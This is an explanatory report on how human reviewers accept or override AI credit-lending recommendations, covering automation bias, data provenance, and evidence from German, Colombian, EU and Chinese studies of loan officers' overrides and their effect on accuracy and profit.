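# Human review of AI lending recommendations when the origin of the data is unclear

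## How a lending decision passes from data to model to human reviewer

Credit underwriting is deciding whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and on what terms. It depends on predicting whether a person or business will repay, and lenders increasingly leave that prediction to software. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 54% of responding financial firms were using or trying out AI to model credit risk.

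Many lenders end the process with a human reviewer, who may be a loan officer, an underwriter or a member of a credit committee. The software recommends approving or refusing the application, and often proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. The reviewer then accepts or changes the recommendation.

### From the form to the notice

An applicant for a consumer loan fills in a form, online or with an employee's help at a branch, and the form limits what the lender can learn. In *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a case study of German lending from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, one banker interviewed complained that online forms leave no room for free text. Applicants cannot explain circumstances that do not fit the boxes. The information lost at this point is mostly soft information, meaning facts about a borrower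 that are hard to put into a database, such as the explanation for a bad month.

The lender then adds its own data on income, spending and account history if the applicant is already a customer. It also buys data from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders and others and sells reports and scores based on them. In Germany this is usually Schufa. A bureau score can reflect missed payments and the number of credit cards and current loans, and some of the records behind it come from businesses outside banking, such as mobile phone companies. Much of the file therefore comes from firms the lender does not control, and one of its most important items, the score, is the output of another company's model.

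From all this the lender's model estimates a probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay as agreed within some fixed period. An estimate of 8% means, roughly, that about eight in every hundred comparable borrowers can be expected to default. The 13 banks that European supervisors questioned in 2025 mainly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants by a succession of splits on variables like income, according to Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*. None of these banks let a model go on learning once it was in use. (Generative AI has a different job where lenders use it: it drafts the written case for a loan, a practice that PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes in business lending.)

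A probability is not yet a recommendation. For that the lender needs a cut-off, and the simplest way to find one is to ask where a loan stops paying for its risk. Let *p* be the probability of default, *g* the gain on a loan that the borrower repays, and *l* the loss on one that defaults. The expected profit is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). If the lender gains €10 on every €100 repaid and loses €60 on every €100 that defaults, the cut-off is 10/70, or about 14%. Real lenders complicate this with capital requirements, growth targets and legal limits, but the cut-off remains a decision of management and not a finding of the model. A lender can also set two cut-offs and send everything between them to a person.

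The application next goes to the reviewer, and then the applicant hears the result. US law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to state its reasons in an adverse action notice. German practice is looser. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), the longer German report on the same case study, found that banks differed widely in how fully and precisely they explained a refusal. If the lender approves the application, it may report the borrower's repayments to the bureau, where they become evidence for the next application.

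### Overrides and the two lending errors

An override is a final decision by the reviewer that differs from the system's recommendation. The reviewer may approve an application that the system recommended refusing, or refuse one that it recommended approving.

A lender can err by making a loan that defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation to refuse may approve a borrower who will repay or one who will default, while a reviewer who overrides a recommendation to approve may prevent a default or turn away someone who would have repaid.

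The two errors do not cost the lender the same amount. In the example above, a default wipes out the gain on six good loans, so a profit-seeking lender will refuse many people who would have repaid. If a hundred applicants each have an estimated risk of 20%, refusing all of them is correct by the lender's arithmetic, although about eighty would have repaid. An error in this sense may happen only because the lender has to decide before the outcome is known, not because anyone made a mistake.

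A bank can see defaults in its accounts but not wrongful refusals because, as Züger and colleagues point out, it can check only the loans it has granted. This makes the evidence on overrides one-sided. The bank can eventually see whether a reviewer was right to approve a loan against the recommendation, but if the reviewer refuses one against it, there is no loan to observe. A habit of needless refusals can therefore persist for years without showing up in the default figures.

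### How much of the decision a person makes

Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without a person's approval. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve an output before the lender uses it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, which lies between the two, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in.

How far a lender automates a decision depends largely on the size of the loan. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that AI supports human decisions in credit scoring, except for small retail loans. It describes these as "sometimes" automated on one page and "often" on another, so the share is unclear. Banks reported closer human oversight for larger applications and more complex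 products. These findings all come from the banks' own accounts, and Singh and colleagues, who summarized them for the ECB's newsletter, warn against extending them to the whole sector.

American online lending is more automated. Upstart, a marketplace that connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, describes over 90% of its loans as fully automated; PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gives 91% for the third quarter of 2025. The company's wording is "no human intervention by Upstart", so a partner bank might still intervene. Small-business lending still relies more on people. For example, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a financial technology company whose loan officers make each decision based on an AI recommendation.

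Human-on-the-loop is harder to count because the ECB's questions had no separate category for it. It best fits small retail loans where a bank automates individual decisions but has staff monitor the model's performance and intervene when something looks wrong.

Some banks in the ECB workshops used "human in the loop" for an employee who only explains a credit decision to a customer on request. That employee approves nothing, so the decision is fully automated. An outsider therefore learns little from a lender's statement that it keeps a human in the loop unless the lender also says what the human may do and at what point.

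### Reviewers at work: the HIIG case study

In their German case study, Züger and colleagues answer that question for consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the rest included debt advisers, lawyers, and representatives of Schufa and BaFin, the German financial regulator.

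The banks described in the paper present the recommendation as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the application, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow means the system has reached no clear result, and the case goes to a risk analyst.

Front-desk staff have effectively no discretion over a clear green or red light. The screen shows the credit score behind the light only if they look it up, which Züger and colleagues report they seldom do. In a yellow case, they may send the analyst a non-binding opinion. A red case gets a second look only if an employee spots something exceptional about it or the customer insists.

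Analysts typically decide one or two cases a day. They see the automated rating alongside all the bank's other information, and they seem largely free to disregard the rating. One credit risk expert said that "people make the decisions", which is true of the yellow cases but mostly a formality for the others.

Züger and colleagues recommend the yellow light as good practice, and it does direct scarce expertise to the cases where the system is least certain. But the light turns yellow when the evidence is mixed, so it can miss evidence that is consistent but false, which matters a great deal when the data is of doubtful origin. If a credit bureau's file wrongly records two unpaid debts, the system will probably show red with high confidence, and the case will go to the employee with the least time, information and authority to question it.

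Some of the overrides described in the interviews seem sensible. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment that easily covered the ten months until his pension began, but the rating system recorded him as having no income. In another case, a bank arranged a mortgage for parents on parental leave because a caseworker found their situation understandable and told the adviser to process it by hand. Züger and colleagues call this a special case handling role and argue that earlier lists of what humans do in automated systems had missed it.

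The same discretion can also lead to a rejection. The adviser with the retirement case recalled colleagues who refused a business he considered sound because the bank had once suffered a default in that industry. A researcher reported hearing a bank's representative say that an employee's bad gut feeling was enough to stop a consumer loan even when everything looked good. The study is good evidence of how banks organise the human step, but it collected accounts and did not follow the loans, so it does not show whether any of these overrides improved the bank's results or whether the human step makes lending more accurate. The study recommends comparisons with full automation.

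Reviewers at the German banks in this study also often misunderstood the system they used. Managers explained that it applied fixed rules written by the bank's management and involved no machine learning, but employees who used it every day called it AI, and some greatly overestimated what it could do. These banks are thus behind in adopting AI compared with those in the ECB's workshops, which the supervisors picked because they used it. The institute's English summary, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (HIIG, 2025), concludes that staff may therefore accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

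Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount or reject a recommendation even when following it would give better results. Both can occur at the same time in different offices of one bank. The bank's incentives also affect how reviewers decide. A bonus for lending volume encourages approvals, and an employee who expects punishment for a wrong decision may prefer to follow the recommendation.

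### Responsibility for evidence that nobody can trace

Even a reviewer with the time and authority to check a recommendation needs to know what it is based on. Two records would help. Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who supplied it, when, and under what authority. Data lineage is the record of what was done to the data between its source and the recommendation. If a phone company reports an unpaid bill, provenance identifies the company and the date of the report. Lineage shows that the bureau matched the bill to this applicant and lowered the score, and that the lender's rules then turned the score into a red light.

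In the HIIG research, Schufa says nothing about individual data suppliers, but it describes regular plausibility checks and spot checks and says errors are rare. A lawyer whom Züger and colleagues interviewed said that, in his experience, certain suppliers had faulty systems, and people who challenged entries from them almost always got the entries deleted. He had never heard that the scoring took a supplier's track record into account. A reviewer who sees only the finished score cannot tell whether it relies on entries from such a supplier.

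The lender may also know little about where the data came from. Singh and colleagues report that only a few of the banks in the 2025 workshops told supervisors they effectively applied data management standards to their AI models. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网财经, reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, while 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances. About 100 firms from across finance, not only lending, completed that survey.

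Someone must answer for the decision, but there is little agreement on who. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility for AI on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of industry respondents, whose most common answer was that it depends on the case. Pedro Machado, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, criticised banks that split ownership of AI between IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions. AI "does not dilute responsibility", he said in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026).

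Inside the bank, the approval carries the reviewer's name. Züger and colleagues note that organisations sometimes add a person to an automated process so that someone can be held liable, and they object that nobody should be liable without the means to influence the outcome. Whatever degree of influence the law requires, a lender can hold a reviewer responsible for approving or refusing a loan when the reviewer has no way to find out who supplied the decisive evidence or what happened to it before the reviewer saw it.

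## Why reviewers accept or reject an AI recommendation

A reviewer who cannot trace the evidence behind a recommendation still has to accept or override it, and either choice can be a mistake. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion leads to the opposite mistake, overriding a correct recommendation.

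Suppose a system recommends refusing a retired man a loan because it has no record of his income, although his file contains a pension notice. A reviewer who follows the recommendation makes an error of commission. A reviewer makes an error of omission if the system recommends a loan to a shop owner and the reviewer fails to notice that the accounts in her file belong to another company. This error is harder to avoid because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to check the accounts.

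Much of the research on these errors concerns older systems than those lenders now use. Romeo and Conti (2025) note in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that earlier reviews dealt with traditional computer-assisted decisions and that research on modern AI in the workplace remains limited.

### How a recommendation changes a reviewer's judgment

A score can influence reviewers before they have decided anything. People who see a figure before estimating a quantity tend to start from that figure and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who would have put an applicant's risk of default at 25% from the file alone may still disagree with the system after seeing its estimate of 8%, but settle on 12%.

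To measure how much a recommendation sways a reviewer, a researcher has to know what the reviewer thought before seeing it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants playing bank loan officers rate how likely they are to approve a loan, then see the system's prediction of repayment and may revise their rating. The risk analysts in the German case study see the automated rating alongside everything else, so their banks cannot tell what they would have decided without it.

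Following a recommendation is also easier and less risky for the reviewer than overriding it. An override takes time, and the reviewer may have to explain it. If the borrower defaults, a reviewer who followed the system bears only part of the blame, while one who overrode it bears all of it. A Minneapolis Fed article on judges' bail decisions distinguishes predictions from recommendations, which decision-makers usually receive together. A prediction estimates what a person will do. A recommendation adds how to act on that estimate, which may change what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose even if the prediction stays the same. A loan officer can defend a refusal more easily if the system recommended it than if the system only gave an 18% probability of default.

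Acceptance also depends on how much attention reviewers pay. Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes and uncovers 60% of wrong recommendations. When one recommendation in five is wrong, the reviewer finds an error about every hour and a half of checking. When one in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes nearly 28 hours. At that rate, a reviewer who skips a check will almost never miss an error, and each time nothing goes wrong, checking seems a little less worthwhile.

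Experience can instead lead staff to resist a recommendation, because they have seen systems fail and often know things about local borrowers that the system does not use. They may be right to resist, but they can also overrate their own judgment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) cites evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople do. Experience also does not correct a loan officer who refuses too many people, because neither the officer nor the bank can see which refusals were needless.

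### When review raises accuracy

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines meaningful human oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, whether human involvement improves quality can be determined from three numbers.

Let *e* be the error rate, the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers overturn, and *f* the false-override rate, the share of correct recommendations that they overturn. As a share of all recommendations, reviewers fix *ed* errors and create (1 − *e*)*f* new ones. Accuracy after review is therefore

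1 − *e* + *ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*,

and review raises accuracy only if

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who detect 30% of the wrong ones fix 15 errors. If they also overturn 2% of the 950 correct ones, they create 19 new errors, and accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.6%. The lender would have made fewer mistakes without these reviewers, even though they left 98% of the correct recommendations alone.

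The trouble is that correct recommendations are so much more numerous. The detection rate has to exceed the false-override rate by a factor of (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 19 when 5% of recommendations are wrong and 99 when 1% are. With a false-override rate of 2%, the reviewers in the example would need to catch more than 38% of the errors. The condition also amounts to saying that more than half of all overrides must be right, and here only 15 of 34 are. (Where the reviewer changes an amount or an interest rate, matters are worse, because an override can replace one wrong figure with another.)

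A lender cannot calculate *d* and *f* from its ordinary records, because they contain no outcomes for refused applicants. To measure them, it would have to slip in test files whose correct answers it already knows.

Accuracy also counts every error equally, although some errors cost lenders more than others. The earlier lender gains €10 on a €100 loan that is repaid and loses €60 on one that defaults. Its reviewers fixed 15 errors and created 19, which lowered accuracy to 94.6%, but the financial effect depends on which errors these were. Suppose every loan was for €100. If the 15 fixes stopped loans that would have defaulted and the 19 new errors were needless refusals, review saved €900 and gave up €190, a net gain of €710. If the 15 fixes instead approved good applicants and the 19 new errors approved borrowers who defaulted, review earned €150 and lost €1,140, a net loss of €990.

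When costs are unequal, two separate thresholds replace the rule that half of all overrides must be right. Both follow from this lender's cut-off of about 14%. Overturning an approval pays if the borrower's chance of default is above the cut-off. Overturning a refusal pays only if that chance is below it, so repayment has to be more than about 86% likely. A reviewer who approved all of the earlier hundred applicants with a 20% risk of default would raise accuracy from 20% to 80% but lose the lender €400.

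These are only the lender's costs. For every default prevented, a reviewer who overturns approvals at the 14% threshold turns away six people who would have repaid. Experiments do not always penalize approving a borrower who defaults more heavily than refusing one who repays. In the loan task of *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, a participant who reported maximum confidence lost ten cents for either error.

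Reviewers may also change how they weigh the two errors once they see a score. In a 2019 paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked laypeople recruited online to predict outcomes in two settings, one of them lending, with the help of an algorithm's risk estimate. The estimate improved accuracy in almost every variant of the experiment. But participants could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm were, and they did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to its performance.

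The follow-up separated people's estimates of risk from the decisions they based on them. Green and Chen had 2,140 participants make simulated decisions about bail or about government loans for home improvement. In the loan setting, people who saw the algorithm's estimate predicted risk more accurately, but they also became more cautious at every level of perceived risk. In effect, they lowered the maximum risk they would accept, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. The participants were laypeople in an online task, not loan officers, so the result is weak evidence of how large such a shift would be in a bank. But it shows that more accurate predictions can come with an unintended change in lending policy.

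### Attention and the quality of the system

The accuracy condition uses a fixed value for *d*, but a reviewer who finds errors less often has less reason to look for them. Dell'Acqua models this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* for recruiters choosing job candidates, and the model carries over easily to loans.

Each applicant is either good or bad, and the system produces a signal *s* between 0 and 1. For good applicants the signal has probability density *as*ᵃ⁻¹, and for bad ones *a*(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹, so high signals point to good applicants. The number *a* measures the system's precision. When *a* = 1 the signal is noise, and as *a* grows without limit the signal becomes perfect. If good and bad applicants are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an applicant is good as

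*P* = *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹).

In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer. Checking the file always reveals the truth, but the effort reduces that value by *C*, which is less than ½, so checking is worth 1 − *C*. Trusting the system is worth *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. The reviewer therefore checks only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, because only then does the system leave enough doubt to justify the effort.

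A more precise system pushes *P* towards 0 or 1 and leaves fewer files in that middle range. With *C* = 0.1, the model gives these figures:

| Precision *a* | System alone is right | Files the reviewer checks | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

Between the second row and the third, the reviewer and the system together perform worse, even though the system itself gets much better. The reviewer is acting reasonably, since their average payoff, counting the effort saved, rises from 0.91 to 0.94, while the lender and its applicants bear the extra errors. Dell'Acqua also proves that algorithm aversion can only help in this model, because a reviewer who underrates the system checks more files.

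That last result depends heavily on the assumption that a check always works. Dell'Acqua concedes that this is a simplification and argues that the tension would remain without it. In lending, the assumption needs more than a small correction. A loan officer cannot find out who will lose a job next year, however hard they try. And if a credit bureau has attached another person's debt to the file, the officer can read it carefully and become more confident in the mistake.

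To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each of them to decide whom to interview from 44 job applications for a post that needed mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested each person's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters worked either without AI or with a system that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told them which. The first 12 applications were practice, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

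The table below adds the estimated effect of each system to the average for recruiters without AI. It leaves out the 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| System's own accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

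Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect systems spent 50% longer on each application, which is the study's strongest result. The better-known claim, that they also decided more accurately than recruiters with the 85% system, has weaker support. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). The difference is barely clear (*p* ≈ 0.05) even on a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence.

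The poor system made recruiters work harder. The better system does not seem to have reduced their effort, since recruiters who had it took about as long as those with no AI. These results fit the incentive in the model but not its prediction that people without useful advice work hardest.

In the same figures, recruiters with the 85% system made about 74% of their decisions correctly, roughly ten points worse than the system alone. By the accuracy condition, their overrides created more errors than they fixed. Even recruiters whose system was almost never wrong rejected its advice about 15% of the time. A firm free to automate would have done best to use the better system without recruiters, so Dell'Acqua's case for a deliberately weaker system applies only where a person must stay involved for some other reason, as in much of lending.

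Recruiters who reported considerable experience gained less from the near-perfect system than the others did (about 11 percentage points against 17), apparently because they kept relying on their own judgment. With the system that was 75% accurate, the experienced recruiters improved, while the others barely did. This suggests that an experienced reviewer's independence is more useful the more often the system is wrong, though the subgroups are small.

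### Credit committees that worked harder

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a field trial that provides evidence against the idea that algorithms make people lazy. The trial took place at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small unsecured loans to small businesses. Few of its borrowers have audited accounts, so a loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by multiplying the number of tables served at lunch by the price of a meal. The officer then takes the application to a committee with the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. If the committee cannot decide, it passes the application to a regional manager or sends the officer out for more information, and both are expensive.

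The bank had commissioned a score that estimated each applicant's risk of default from information already in the file. Over four months in eight branches, Paravisini and Schoar randomly assigned about 1,400 applications to one of three procedures. For some applications, the committee decided without the score, as it always had. For others, it saw the score at the start. For the rest, it knew that a score was coming but had to record a provisional decision before seeing it, and could then change that decision.

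When committees had a score, they spent 16% longer on each application, adding about 45 seconds to an average of 4.7 minutes. The extra time went mainly into harder cases, such as large loans. The share of cases left undecided fell by 4.6 percentage points from 11%.

In the trial's third procedure, about 75% of the increase in decisions came before the committee had seen the score, and committees almost never revised a decision afterwards. Since they could not yet have learned anything from the score, they were responding to the knowledge that it would appear a moment later, in front of colleagues.

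Paravisini and Schoar do not claim to know exactly why this worked. Members' pay did not depend on the score. The score may have protected members from blame, so that they decided borderline cases they would otherwise have referred to a higher level. It may also have discouraged them from promoting a friend's application. The researchers also checked the loan results for signs that members were fitting their decisions to the score and ignoring what they knew about the borrower. Default rates did not change significantly in the randomised comparison. Defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower in the eight trial branches than in similar branches outside the trial, but that estimate is only weakly significant. Neither comparison suggests that lending got worse.

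The results of the trial and Dell'Acqua's experiment can be reconciled because the reviewers received different kinds of help. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were given an answer to the question he paid them to answer, so they could save effort by copying it. The Colombian committees received a number that didn't include a proposed loan amount, and in the third procedure they received it too late to copy, so it served as a check on their work. A lender that wants its reviewers to put in effort therefore has some reason to make them commit to a decision before they see the recommendation.

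The trial offers only limited support because it counted decisions, not correct decisions. Committees that decide more often may not decide better, and the results do not include a detection rate. The difference between applications with and without scores had also disappeared by the third month. Paravisini and Schoar explain this by saying that committees had learned to guess the score from the file, which would mean that the benefit had spread to every case. Four months is also a short time to test whether attention lasts, and measuring fatigue requires records of real loans over longer periods.

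### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Both studies examine whether people work harder with an algorithm. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, examined whether people would stop an algorithm that discriminates. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 in banking and the rest in human resources.

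Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the design of the same experiment in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. To get borrowers, they recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to play a trust game. Each player received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return. The average was 108. The players also did a timed addition task, which stood in for job performance.

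The team then trained two systems for each task to predict who would do well. The discriminatory system, which they call "generic", used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The fair system left out gender and nationality.

Of the bankers, 225 chose without AI, 239 had the fair system and 241 had the discriminatory one. Each banker picked one applicant to lend to from each of 12 pairs. Those with AI saw each applicant's overall grade and a grade for every characteristic the system used. The bankers' pay depended on what one of their chosen applicants had returned in the trust game. The team told participants which system they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

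The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed both systems to the same small extent. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also rated the fair system no fairer than the other. People who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more than others did, so a lender may learn very little from asking its reviewers how much they rely on it.

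The bankers did not benefit from deciding independently of the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues calculate that the applicants the bankers chose returned about 109 units without AI, 107 with the fair system and 110 with the discriminatory one, which is no better than picking at random. If the bankers had followed the recommendations, the returns would have been 115 with the fair system and 120 with the discriminatory one. Those two figures probably overstate how well the systems would perform on new applicants, because the systems were assessing people from the same pool they had been trained on.

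The discriminatory system shifted choices towards men and, more clearly, towards Germans. Without AI, participants overall leaned towards women. The accounts differ in emphasis on how the discriminatory system changed this. The conference paper reports that it led participants to discriminate against women, while the longer report describes a weaker preference for women overall and a reversal among male participants. The fair system reduced the gender imbalance but did not change German participants' preference for German applicants.

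A bank should be careful about applying these results. Sending money back in a game is an act of generosity or fairness that no contract or debt collector enforces, and it may have little to do with repaying a loan. The bankers could not refuse both applicants, as a loan officer can. They had no feedback, and since they did no better than chance on their own, they had no evident skill to help them resist a bad recommendation. Bankers who chose without AI showed no bias by gender or nationality. Most important for lending, the main estimates of influence pool the bankers with the recruiters, so one cannot tell from them how far the discriminatory system moved bankers in particular.

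The experiment does undermine the assumption that a human reviewer will notice discrimination and correct for it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that "human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination". The evidence is good enough for that modest claim, because the participants were professionals, more than half of them used decision-support systems at work, and the instructions described the problem in advance.

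### How weak adherence and biased influence coexist

People who mostly ignore a system can still pick up its bias. A reviewer who disregards the system in nine pairs out of ten and follows it in the tenth would still agree with it by chance in about half of the nine. The reviewer would therefore pick the system's choice in 45% + 10% = 55% of pairs, which is the rate in the experiment.

If reviewers with no preference for either nationality judge a thousand pairs, each with one German and one Italian, and the system always favours the German, about 550 Germans and 450 Italians get loans. The reviewers' own reasons for choosing an applicant vary and largely cancel out. The system's influence on each decision is small, but it adds up because it always favours the German.

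The same weak influence explains why the bankers earned no more. By choosing the recommended applicant 55% of the time instead of 50%, they made only a tenth of the gain they would have made by following every recommendation. With the discriminatory system, that is about one unit in the trust game, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between participants. The bankers therefore lost nearly all the benefit of the system's accuracy, while its bias still affected their choices enough to matter.

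Gaudeul and colleagues also asked participants beforehand which sort of applicant they favoured. These preferences affected choices about equally whether participants had the fair system, the discriminatory system or no system. This counts against one fear in the literature, that people would use an unbiased recommendation as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. But it also means that a reviewer's preference and a system's bias add together. A reviewer who prefers Germans will favour them more if the system is also biased towards them, and a fair system does not cancel the reviewer's own preference.

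In interviews after the experiment, professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Explanations in this form did not meet those needs, since the screen had already shown how each characteristic, including gender and nationality, affected the grade. A bank whose reviewers went against the system in 45% of cases would probably take this as proof that they were thinking for themselves. To detect how the recommendations had skewed their decisions, the bank would have to compare their approvals with those of similar reviewers who saw no recommendation.

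## What loan officers' overrides do to lending results

Experiments can show how a recommendation sways reviewers, but only data from real loans can show whether their overrides make money. The most detailed evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' study of a licensed small-business lender in Zhejiang, China.

From 2016 to 2020, the company's loan officers made every decision. An AI model then decided alone until mid-2023. By then, regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so the model had less room to charge risky borrowers more. Competition was also pushing the company towards business owners for whom it expected soft information to matter more. It hired experienced officers from other lenders and gave them the final decision.

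A customer officer helps the applicant fill in the form and collects the financial statements. The model then draws on more than 20,000 variables from the central bank's credit registry, data vendors and records of personal spending. It produces a report that recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, gives an amount, interest rate and term. The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. The loan officer decides and must write down the reasons and any new information. The loan officer can add to the model's information but can hardly audit it, because half an hour is too short to check 20,000 variables.

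The company approved 28,198 loans in 2024. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 of them, the work of 24 officers, leaving out mainly loans that had not yet fallen due. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in this sample. Overrides in the other direction were rare, according to the company. The officers also lent more, for longer and more cheaply than the AI proposed:

| Average terms | AI recommendation | Officer's decision |
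|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

### The gain per loan

Chen and colleagues calculate the profit on each loan from the client's actual payments and estimate what the company would have made on the AI's terms. They measure the officer's contribution as

100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent.

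In a worked example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer changed it to 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The client borrowed 100,000 yuan, and the company made a profit of 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that the client would have borrowed half as much with half the limit, for an estimated profit of 3,491 yuan. By this estimate, the officer's change added 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount lent.

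On average, officers added about 0.2%, with a standard deviation of about 6%. They lowered the estimated profit on roughly 43% of the loans. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. Each officer approved an average of 792 loans in 2024, so the difference comes to about 830,000 yuan a year per officer, before subtracting the officer's pay.

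Most of this gain comes from lending more. In the worked example, the company earned 5.9 yuan on every 100 it lent, but would have earned 7.0 on the AI's terms. The officer's loan earned more in total only because it was twice as large. If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar client on the AI's terms, it would have made 6,982 yuan in total, about 1,000 more than it did. The officers' contribution is a real gain only if the company had no better use for the extra money.

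Chen and colleagues also tried assuming that each client borrows a fixed amount regardless of the limit, capped at the limit the AI would have set. They consider this unrealistic because clients with higher limits do borrow more. But an officer may set a high limit because the client wants to borrow a lot, in which case halving the limit would not have halved the borrowing. If borrowing is assumed to be fixed, most of the patterns described below become weaker.

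### Which overrides paid

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written reasons to see what soft information the officers had used. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of these comments by topic, and a language model trained on their work sorted the rest. The table shows how much an officer's contribution differed, in percentage points of the amount lent, when each condition held. Figures in italics could easily be due to chance.

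| Condition | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written comment | 25% | +0.37 | *+0.26* | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | *+0.02* | +0.47 |
| Family support | 13% | +0.46 | *+0.20* | +0.79 |
| Lawsuit or odd cash flow explained | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | *+0.15* |
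| Officer and client from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | *−0.31* |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | *−0.20* |
| Officer behind on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Client has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.23 | *0.00* | −0.60 |
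| Just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | *−0.22* | −0.85 |

Soft information helped. For example, one officer noted that a client's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. A model with the right debt figure could still have misjudged what it meant for the future. But soft information can also be poorly sourced. A note that a client's son will help with repayments may be based only on what the family said in an online meeting.

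Loan officers contributed less when they came from the same province as the client, which Chen and colleagues attribute to favouritism. Loan officers also contributed less in remote areas, a result that is more directly relevant to unreliable data. They are supposed to visit the customer officers who submit applications, partly to stop them from misrepresenting clients, and remote areas are harder to visit. Weaker checks on customer officers may explain the lower contribution there, although remote areas could differ in other ways.

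The company also showed each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in its meeting room. Officers who were behind the usual pace when they approved a loan added 0.7 points less. The number of approvals was a key target, so these officers had an obvious reason to approve a doubtful client.

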